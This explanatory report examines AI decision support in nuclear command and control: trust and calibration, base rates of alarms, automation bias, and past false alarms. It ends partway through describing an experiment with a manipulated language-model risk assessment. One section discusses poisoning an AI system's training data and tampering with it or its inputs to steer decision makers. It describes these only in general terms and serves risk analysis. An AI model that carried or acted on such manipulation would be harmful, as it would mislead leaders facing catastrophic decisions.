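# AI Advice to Nuclear Decision Makers: Trust, Manipulation and Bias

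## How advice reaches a nuclear decision maker and where AI could enter

Nine states possess nuclear weapons. Each needs some way to detect an attack, decide whether to use its weapons, and get an order to the crews who would launch them. The people, procedures and systems that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Several nuclear states have pledged that humans will keep control of the decision, but the person who decides sees very little of the evidence first-hand. A president hears about a possible attack from advisers, who hear about it from officers, who read the output of instruments and software. Artificial intelligence could change what the president is told without breaking any of these pledges.

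No public evidence shows an AI system like ChatGPT advising a head of state on nuclear use. The worry is mostly that AI may help staff at lower levels produce warnings, assessments and lists of options that a leader with only minutes to decide cannot check. How badly such advice could mislead a leader depends a good deal on where AI enters the process.

### From the sensor to the president

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the means of exercising it. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives both definitions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Some estimates put NC3 at 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research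 Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress.

NC2 has five functions. At a workshop in February 2025, 30 nuclear and AI specialists discussed where AI would be more or less dangerous in NC2. The right-hand column below gives their views, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

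| Function | What it covers | The workshop's view of AI there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Little risk, and possible gains in safety |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear use, which give leaders their menu of options | Higher risk; would need a great deal of accurate data |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Low stakes where rule-based software merges warning data; more worry about AI that generates text or images |
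| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on nuclear use | Higher risk, including for software that only supports the decision |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to strike, to stop, or to disable weapons | Could help to verify identities and signals in communications |

A warning passes through situation monitoring into decision-making. It can start before a launch. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described a first stage of intelligence "indicators", when a cycle of provocation begins (openparliament.ca). After a launch, satellites detect the rocket's heat, and their ground stations process the data before sending it on, according to *Missile Warning*, a 2003 text on the US satellites of the time. The first officer to see a warning was therefore looking at data that machines had already processed.

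That officer works for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* described the next steps as of 1985. The NORAD command director contacted sensor sites around the world to find out whether the launch was a valid threat. Meanwhile, the command center at the Pentagon opened a conference call with NORAD and the bomber and missile command, and the director told the participants whether the missile threatened North America. Crews did this routinely for foreign launches. Command names have changed since, and the current procedure is largely secret.

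If the threat looks real, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the country's most senior military officer) and other advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2018). These advisers describe the possible attack, and the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for responding. Only the president can authorize nuclear use. Advisers may counsel the president, but they must transmit the order once the president gives it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) quotes a description of the system as "not designed to debate the decision".

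An early safeguard in this chain is dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a missile warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and ground radar. The idea is that whatever fools a heat sensor probably won't fool a radar at the same moment. STRATCOM uses dual phenomenology to set the threat level for a possible missile that satellites have detected, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*.

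An invented example shows how much a second sensor can help, and how much that depends on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that both do so in the same month is 1 in 10,000. Now add a shared fault, such as an error in software that handles both data streams, with a 1 in 500 chance of causing false alarms in both that month. The chance of a joint false alarm rises about twentyfold, to roughly 1 in 480, almost entirely because of the shared fault. This matters for AI because merging data from many sensors is one of its most commonly proposed uses. A program that merges the streams could perform better than either sensor alone and still weaken the check, unless someone also monitors each sensor separately.

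A single sensor's mistake can get partway up the chain before anyone stops it. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference, which is more serious than the routine call. The National Security Archive describes the episode in *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

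### The minutes available

A long-range missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. If the president wanted to retaliate before the attack damaged US weapons or the command system, everything from detection to launch would have to happen within that time. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, and the agency's *Defense Primer* (2024) keeps that estimate.

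The US government does not appear to have published how the remaining minutes are divided, but they can be roughly estimated. The Cold War radar line in the north was meant to give 15 to 25 minutes' warning of a mass attack, so on a 30-minute flight, radar would have confirmed the attack 5 to 15 minutes after launch. If the president took another 10 minutes, 5 to 15 would remain for assessing the threat, assembling the conference, sending the order and launching. For the submarine missile, if the president still took 10 minutes, about five would remain for everything else, including detection.

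These are worst cases. According to a study of presidential decision time by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a president may have hours or days to decide, and can always wait and gather more information, though waiting could leave the country worse off in some circumstances. The ten-minute limit applies only if the president chooses to retaliate before the missiles land.

The problem is worse for India and Pakistan because they are neighbors, and missiles between them would arrive sooner than any between Russia and the United States. The political scientist Nathan Orlando, whose 2026 journal article is the subject of RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, thinks newer weapons could shrink the window to three minutes.

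States have also arranged launch authority differently. The Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the top leadership, automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system. The final step was still left to a human, but that person would have had no head of state to consult, and their authority to fire would have come from a machine's assessment. Outside specialists think China's command is becoming more centralized, but they infer this from very little public information.

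The usual argument for bringing in AI is that deadlines are short, and faster analysis should leave the leader more time to think. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop saw that quick analysis could instead encourage quick decisions and lead both sides to move faster. They also noted that governments can create decision time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine, and that nobody had compared the options.

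### What the software does, and four kinds of advice

A decision support system is software that gives a person assessments, forecasts or recommended actions and leaves the choice to that person. A route planner is a familiar example. Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote by hand, such as raising an alert when an object climbs at a certain speed along a certain path. Machine learning replaces many of these rules with patterns that the software extracts from examples. This makes the software more flexible but harder to inspect, because no programmer wrote down the reason for a given output.

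Predictive AI, as the workshop report uses the term, sorts data, spots anomalies or makes forecasts, for instance by finding launchers in satellite photographs. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. A language model is a generative AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a prompt. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text, and further training shapes it to give useful answers. A language model can summarize a thousand intelligence reports or draft a list of military options. It can also produce a fluent but false statement, which specialists call a hallucination, because training rewards fluency more directly than truth.

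Advice to a nuclear decision maker can answer at least four different questions, which are worth separating because they differ in how anyone could test the answers.

Detection means determining whether something happened, such as whether a missile left a particular field. There is a definite answer, which usually becomes clear within minutes, and ordinary test launches provide examples to learn from. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Another proposal would compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with signatures on file.

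Judging whether a launch is an attack, a test or an accident is harder than detecting it. Agahi argues that software may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a genuine threat. Sensors don't measure intent, and the adversary's leaders may not yet have decided what they intend.

The company Rhombus Power sells a forecasting product to the US government. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that it made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78 percent, with about 7,000 misses, or 19 a day. But the percentage is close to meaningless without knowing what the predictions were about. A system can be right very often by predicting that tomorrow will resemble today, but those predictions would fail in a nuclear crisis, when events depart from the usual pattern.

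Recommending an option requires value judgments as well as facts. To rank a limited strike above waiting, a system or its designers must have assigned weights to lives, territory, credibility and the chance of a wider war. Even a perfect forecast would not determine those weights. Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that some advocates of AI want it to help commanders, including the president, choose among such options.

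In practice, the four questions get mixed together. A warning display that shows only a detected track addresses just the first. A language model asked to "summarize the situation" may report a launch, call it hostile, predict a second wave and suggest a response in one smooth paragraph, without indicating that the evidence is weaker for everything after the launch.

### What is publicly known by late 2026

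Some automation in US early warning is old and in daily use. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States uses rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to merge data from multiple command centers for tactical warning. The military has also used narrow AI tools for years to process signals intelligence. Human operators still interpret the warning systems' output. Public reporting does not make clear whether generative AI plays any role in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

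Shanahan wrote a few months later that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal NC2 procedures. This seems to contradict the earlier statement, most likely because the two use "AI" differently. Early-warning systems have long used AI if the term includes handwritten rules, but in 2025 there was almost no public evidence of modern machine learning playing a direct part in the nuclear decision process.

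STRATCOM has since changed how it describes AI. In October 2024 its then commander, Gen. Anthony Cotton, said that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, 2024). In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use" AI to speed up decision-making. By March 2026 his successor, Adm. Richard Correll, was saying that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball quotes this from a passage about interpreting large streams of data.

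That change from the future tense to the present deserves some weight, but it's still hard to say what the statement refers to. STRATCOM's work includes intelligence, logistics and conventional operations, and "data streams" could describe any of them. In August 2026 Correll told an intelligence conference that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst, and that decision-support and wargaming tools can quickly model missions for leaders. He also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

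Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, said in June that nuclear integration "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The evidence above doesn't contradict this, because Correll was describing one command and they were describing the priorities of the whole department. They named one use inside the nuclear system on which work continues, NC3 cybersecurity, and reported that US forces had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

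Plans for AI go further than its confirmed use. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Correll said in August that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it modernized NC3. Officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* hope that AI will speed up decision cycles, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use a nuclear weapon. Participants at the 2025 workshop heard that much of the US system is not modern enough to run such software.

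The New Republic alleges that the AI behind recent conventional strikes is on its way into nuclear operations, particularly those "left of launch", which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they are fired. It cites a $200 million US Air Force contract for Rhombus's strategic decision platform, and a trade publication's report that the firm tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. Rhombus officials say the company helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation. The contract shows that the Air Force is paying for strategic forecasting, but not that any nuclear warning center uses the platform, and the India–Pakistan account comes from the company selling the product.

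There is even less evidence about Russia and China. Perimeter shows that Moscow once accepted a large degree of automation, but Schwartz and Horowitz treat AI-controlled launch by Russia only as a possibility to prepare for. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each military integrates AI is "a well-kept secret". The China specialists at the 2025 workshop could offer hypotheses about motive, such as worry about whether China's missiles would survive a first strike, but little about actual systems. They observed that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is combining AI with nuclear forces, an assumption that can shape a crisis even if it is false.

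Probably the most important way AI could enter nuclear advice requires no decision to "put AI in NC3". An analyst might use a language model to condense reports on an adversary's missile brigades. The summary goes into an intelligence estimate, the estimate sets the assumptions of a war plan, and the plan supplies the options that a commander reads out to the president. All of this could happen without AI in any formal nuclear system. Shanahan considers this kind of indirect integration "all but certain" and warns that leaders may not know it has happened. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) makes a similar case, drawing on the wars in Ukraine and Iran, though its examples are conventional and it identifies no nuclear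 deployment.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the US pledge of human control, argues in the same ChinaTalk conversation that AI has to be "throughout our NC3 complex" because it will help so much with warning and detection. He thinks only the decision to use the weapons needs protecting. That position works if warning and decision can be separated, but Shanahan's account of the indirect route gives reason to doubt that they can.

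### Error, bias and manipulation

Advice can be wrong in three ways that call for different remedies.

An honest error is a mistake that nobody intended. Orlando recounts that on 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent probability because its signals had bounced off the rising Moon. Engineers can find and fix the cause of such an error, and until they do, a second sensor of a different type has a good chance of catching it.

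Biased advice leans systematically in one direction because of the data, objectives or values built into the system. A model trained to rate military exercises using the files of analysts who habitually assumed the worst will tend to classify ordinary exercises as preparations for attack. More files from the same analysts will make it more consistent but not more accurate. Checking satellite data against radar, known as dual phenomenology, is little help because the model may misinterpret movements that both sensors detected correctly.

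Manipulated advice is advice that someone has deliberately altered, through the system or its inputs, to steer the person who receives it. An attacker might add doctored examples to the training data, a technique called data poisoning. Correll's list of threats includes tampering with hardware, software and firmware to "shape, deny or delay decision-making at critical moments". An attacker might instead corrupt the information the system receives in use. Shanahan gives the example of faked audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis. Correll, in Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026), describes states experimenting with deepfakes meant to affect government decisions as well as public opinion.

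Manipulation differs from error and bias in that an opponent chooses when it takes effect. An unintended flaw will usually show up eventually in routine use, and a consistent bias should appear if someone keeps a long enough record. But a tampered system can perform perfectly through years of testing and then fail on the day its attacker cares about, so a good record is much weaker evidence against manipulation than against error.

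The decision maker may be unable to tell which of these has happened, because all three can put the same words, "attack probable", on the briefing page. They can also combine. For example, an adversary who learns that a system gives too much weight to troop movements can exploit this by moving troops, without breaking into the system.

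## What it means to trust machine advice, and why rare events make it hard

A leader who cannot check a warning still has to decide how much weight to give it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem for decades in cockpits, factories and ships, and most of their terms apply to nuclear advice. However, nuclear decision makers can't rely on the usual solution, which is to let people learn from experience how good the machine is.

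### Trust, reliance and whether the advice deserves either

Trust is a person's expectation that advice will serve their purpose when they cannot fully check it. Reliance is acting on the advice, whether or not the person trusts it. This distinction follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a much-cited review of research on how people use automated systems, which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Lee and See point out that many things can keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on.

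In nuclear warning, time pressure can also make people rely completely on software they distrust. Suppose a duty officer thinks the new threat-assessment software is poor. An alarm comes in, the missile could land within 15 minutes, and the only other assessment available would take 20, so he passes on the software's assessment. An investigator who looked only at his actions would conclude that he believed the software, while a superior who had asked his opinion the week before would have concluded that he would never depend on it.

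Trustworthiness is how much the advice deserves to be trusted, given how often and in what ways it is wrong. If two systems each fail on one day in a thousand, but one fails at random and the other fails whenever an adversary holds a large exercise, the second is much more dangerous.

Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on advice and how reliable the advice is. Lee and See define it in terms of trust instead, which matters only when trust and reliance differ, as they did for the duty officer. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that could have helped. They use "abuse" for automating a task without due regard for how the people who work with the system will then perform. Abuse may be the most relevant here, because a president's good judgment can do little to make up for a procedure that allows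 only ten minutes and provides only a machine-written summary.

A person's trust can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in the cases that matter most. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust follows the particular function a system is performing and the conditions at that moment. Software that tracks missiles well may be poor at judging intent, and software that is reliable in peacetime may not be in a crisis. People can make such distinctions. In simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those operators could see that the controllers were separate. Someone reading a single paragraph that mixes detection with judgments of intent has much less information for telling the two apart.

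Some writers object to using the word "trust" for machines, because trust between people involves a belief about the other person's goodwill, and software has none. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study of military command, uses the word to mean only expectations about performance, not motives. It adds that in mature applications, people will probably be trusting the system's provider as well as the system. Providers do have motives, so trusting them still involves a belief about their goodwill.

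### What makes people trust a system

The most obvious basis for trust is a track record. According to Lee and See, trust falls after a failure and recovers only gradually, and a system's worst behavior affects trust more than its average behavior. A small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large, constant one, because people learn to work around the constant one. People also check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing even while it makes occasional mistakes.

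A missing track record can be a reason for caution. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were incoming, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that he knew the satellite system was new and relatively untested.

People sometimes trust a system before seeing its track record, though. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators read a description of an automated system's purpose and had high trust in that purpose from the start. A new president is in much the same position after a first briefing on the warning system.

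People without experience of a system can also base their trust on claims about how it was tested. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI aid. They predicted that people would rely more on an aid described as having had more testing and training, and they report that describing an aid as highly or less competent did affect the results. They also distinguish trust that comes from familiarity with a system from confidence in the people who built and tested it. A head of state's trust would nearly always be the second kind. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about heads of state because, as Horowitz and Kahn say, identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel.

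An AI adviser can display a precise confidence figure without having a track record to support it. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI and nuclear ethics, opens with a fictional AI adviser that recommends a demonstration nuclear strike and gives it "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness". Nobody has a record of demonstration nuclear strikes from which to measure such a figure, although the decimal place suggests measurement. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the events it calls 70 percent likely happen. Checking this requires many comparable forecasts with known outcomes.

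The tone that inspires confidence also seems to depend on the listener, though tone doesn't make the advice any better. Lee and See report that dominant users prefer software with advice worded as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users prefer "Perhaps you should do this".

A fluent explanation probably increases trust too, though the evidence is less direct. According to Lee and See, people tend to trust automation when they can understand how it works and its method seems to suit the situation. They were writing long before today's language models, which will explain almost any answer on request. The explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer, so a reader could feel that they understand the system without knowing anything more about it.

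What colleagues say about a warning system also affects how people respond to it. People reasonably respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms. But in one experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowdown, even though the participants had their own experience of the system.

### How the machine drops out of sight

Most of this research is about a person dealing directly with a machine, but a president deals mainly with people. Suppose that software examines satellite images and reports a 60 percent chance that mobile launchers are leaving a base. An analyst who knows that the software is usually good at this writes that the launchers are "probably dispersing". A briefer with half a minute to speak tells the president, "They're dispersing their launchers." Nobody has lied, and each person had decent grounds for trusting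 their source. But the president doesn't hear the 60 percent estimate or learn that it came from a machine, and so is left to judge the briefer's competence, which isn't the problem.

People often trust someone because of their role. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust without knowing them because of the education and regulation behind the title. They warn that such trust can collapse in abnormal situations, because the assurances behind it apply to normal ones.

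In one experiment, participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust developed similarly in both cases and dropped quickly when performance declined. But participants' decisions to hand over control depended more strongly on trust when they knew they were dealing with a machine. This may be because people feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does, but share responsibility with a colleague.

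Other work in the same review found that people were more likely to disregard an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. If this holds in a command center, people would resist machine advice less when a human presented it. This is an inference, since neither experiment involved a nuclear briefing or advice that passed through several people.

Losing track of the source can also make one opinion look like two. If two intelligence agencies use the same language model to summarize the same reports, their briefers may agree because the model made the same mistake twice. A president who didn't know about the model would reasonably find the agreement reassuring. This is a practical reason for the disclosure Shanahan wants.

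### What an alarm is worth

How likely an alarm is to be real depends both on how accurate the warning system is and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Statisticians call the second of these the prior probability, or the base rate when it comes from a count of past cases.

A hypothetical system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of quiet periods. The table shows how it would perform over a million periods at different prior probabilities of attack.

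| Chance of attack in a period, before any alarm | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

The system is the same in every row. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, because the system is 990 times as likely to sound during an attack (99 percent) as during a quiet period (0.1 percent). Odds of 1 to 9,999 before the alarm become roughly 1 to 10, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 1.

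In the second row, ten out of eleven alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 0.1 percent, so a rate that low doesn't make an alarm 99.9 percent certain. In 1960, the Greenland radar reported an attack with a probability of 99.9 percent. However that figure was calculated, an officer would have needed to know what prior it assumed, if any.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) explains why such misunderstandings keep happening in defense projects. Developers ask what share of threats a system catches, while operators ask what share of its alarms are real. The paper's example is an imaginary cargo scanner that catches 90 percent of bombs and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless items. If 1 item in 100 contains a bomb, only 15 percent of alarms are real. Sending the flagged items through a second, better scanner raises this to 78 percent, but the two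 scanners together catch only 88 percent of bombs.

A second sensor does the same for missile warning. In the 1-in-10,000 case, if a second sensor of equal quality that fails independently also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 9 to 99 percent. If it raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. This is the argument for dual phenomenology. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* says Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors, together with optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, undermines this safeguard.

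### Who supplies the prior?

Cazares suggests estimating the prior for cargo roughly from historical data or intelligence tips, but there is very little historical data on nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* therefore treats the probability as a degree of belief, and acknowledges that such estimates rest on little evidence. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* tries to derive a usable probability from the severity of wars, but most wars have little in common with a nuclear first strike.

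In practice, somebody supplies a prior, even if nobody calls it that, as Petrov did when satellites reported five missiles. He thought it unlikely that the Americans would attack with so few, according to bidt's *Risks of AI based early warning and decision making systems in missile defence*. He was judging both how likely an attack was and what a real one would look like, and the calculation needs both. His reasoning was easy to state, so a colleague could have disputed it.

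A machine's prior can be much harder to find. Software that learns from examples gets its prior from the mix of examples it was trained on. Developers often add extra examples of rare events so that the software learns to recognize them. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the probabilities it gives for those events will be too high. The base rate also matters when designers set the threshold for an alarm, and Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who did not consider it.

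People can also count the same intelligence twice. Suppose the system has already taken account of a week of rising tension and used a prior of 1 in 100, so its alarm comes with a probability of 91 percent. An adviser says, "And they've been mobilizing all week," and everyone feels surer, even though the 91 percent already reflects the mobilization. To avoid this, they would need to know what went into the number, which a summary is unlikely to include.

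### Why experience cannot settle the matter

Some parts of the calculation can be checked against experience. Early-warning crews see many days without an attack, and eight years without a false alarm would be good evidence that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such days. Test launches show whether the sensors detect missiles. But no state has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, so nobody has a set of real attacks for testing whether software recognizes one.

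Crises are also too few and too varied to show how often a system gives false alarms during one, and a flawless record on quiet days wouldn't show it either. In the fourth row of the table, a crisis has raised the prior to 1 in 100 and an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real. If the crisis also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, for instance because both sides were moving forces in unfamiliar ways, that likelihood would fall to 50 percent.

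To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a government would have to run about 30,000 independent trials without a single error. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through *n* trials without an error would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 30,000. One error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. At one trial a day, 30,000 trials would take about 82 years.

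The world has gone almost exactly that long without a nuclear attack. If every day since August 1945 had been an independent trial with the same risk, the record would just about show that the daily chance of an attack was below 1 in 10,000. But the days of the Cuban missile crisis were very different from an average day, so a low long-run average is a poor guide to the risk in the next crisis.

The trials would also have to be independent and representative of the conditions in which the system will work. Thirty thousand variations on one imagined attack could all share the same unrealistic assumption, so they would count as far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. If the developers retrain the software halfway through, the earlier results describe a system that has since changed.

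### Simulation, exercises and conventional war

Airliner warning systems are tested without crashing airliners, and AI advice for rare events might be tested in a similar way. Balis and O'Neill want armed forces to experiment more with AI in training and exercises, and *AI In The Line Of Fire* recommends scenarios in which commanders practice questioning it. Most of the experiments on trust in automation used simulations too.

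Much of the reply is right. Simulations can find faults cheaply, and a single failure proves that a system can fail. They can also show officers what the system's mistakes look like. They are much less useful for proving that serious mistakes are rare, because the people who write the scenarios decide what an attack looks like. Passing shows only that the system can recognize the kinds of attack its testers thought of.

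Exercises may also teach crews to trust alarms too much. Suppose half of all exercises include an attack, because a drill without one seems like a waste of time. With the invented system above, 99.9 percent of alarms during exercises would be correct, and crews would learn to expect that. On an ordinary day, when the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the same alarm would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

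Conventional war involves real adversaries and real mistakes, so it is probably a good test of whether software can detect and track missiles. But it distorts the prior in the same way. Where missiles arrive every few days, most alarms will be real, and the system will earn a reputation that it would not deserve on a nuclear watch in peacetime. Designers of conventional systems may also have made different compromises. The Nautilus Institute describes a US doctrine for regional missile warning that accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert forces. That is sensible when a false warning usually just sends people to a shelter unnecessarily. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, which is sympathetic to using AI, still describes simply moving conventional decision-support tools into nuclear command as an unacceptable risk.

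Exercises could include false alarms at about the expected rate, which would make them more realistic. Crews would then stand down from about ten false alarms for every simulated attack. They would have a much better idea of how often an alarm means an attack, but they might also start ignoring alarms. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation altogether.

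## What experiments and past alarms show about over-reliance and rejection

Researchers use "algorithm aversion" for ignoring a machine that is right and "automation bias" for believing one that is wrong. The evidence on both consists of a few famous incidents and a handful of experiments, one of which is fairly close to the nuclear case.

Automation bias is trusting a machine over one's own evidence when the machine is wrong. Following its wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, an officer might report an attack because the software shows one, although the radar screen in front of him is empty. Missing a danger because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission. For example, an analyst might notice fuel trucks at a missile base, see that the software hasn't flagged them, and move on to the next photograph.

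The condition about one's own evidence matters because an officer with no other evidence is right to believe a machine that is nearly always correct, even if it turns out to be wrong that time.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is correct or better than one's own judgment. Suppose a commander is right six times in ten on some type of question and the software is right nine times in ten. If he routinely overrules it, he shows aversion, even though he will sometimes be right to do so.

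### Thule, Petrov and the Vincennes

In 1960, the radar at Thule in Greenland detected the Moon and reported a Soviet attack, but the officers who received the report did not believe it. In the usual telling, one of them asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. If so, they had strong evidence, unavailable to the radar system, that the report was wrong, because the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the United States while its leader was there. That evidence made it fairly easy for them to avoid automation bias.

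Stanislav Petrov had less evidence in 1983, when he doubted a satellite warning because the system was new and showed only five missiles. The Stanley Center, a US policy organization, thinks another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack up the chain of command. That's plausible, though nobody can check it. Such a report would not have started a war by itself, because the officer's superiors would have had to believe it too.

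People often cite Petrov as a reason for keeping humans involved, and his case shows that a person can use knowledge the system lacks. But an officer with equally good reasons could still be wrong. Petrov's rule that a real attack would be large could have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) uses this as an example of algorithm aversion. Citing an earlier policy brief, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the paper says that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their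 own mistaken judgment.

The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Misreading or ignoring correct measurements is a little different from overruling a computer's conclusion, so "identified" may be too strong a word. Still, the information in the ship's computers was more accurate than what the crew believed.

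Petrov and the Vincennes crew both disregarded a machine whose output conflicted with what they already thought. A standing instruction to trust your own judgment over the machine's would have helped in 1983 and done harm in 1988. Petrov had better reasons for his judgment. He had a general idea of what an attack should look like and knew of a specific weakness in the system, whereas the crew's belief that the aircraft was diving to attack conflicted with their own ship's altitude readings.

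Air defense has also produced the opposite failure. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, killed three people. Errors in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Automation bias may not be the right name for this. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organization's senior officers, and an operator who follows the procedures may not be biased.

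These incidents can't show how common either mistake is. People remember them because something dramatic happened or nearly did, and nobody records the ordinary days when an operator sensibly accepted or rejected a machine's output. Estimating these rates requires experiments.

### An adviser that urged a first strike

The experiment closest to nuclear advice is in an unpublished undergraduate thesis by Tao Burga, which he summarizes in *AI-nuclear integration*. He wrote the thesis for an honors degree at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a staff profile from IAPS, the think tank he later joined.

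Burga put 113 people through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. The indicators ranged from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean the enemy had switched to secret channels. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

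Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment. They believed it came from a language model with extra training on military and nuclear material, but Burga had manipulated it. The assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators, so participants had no reason to think the model had information they lacked.

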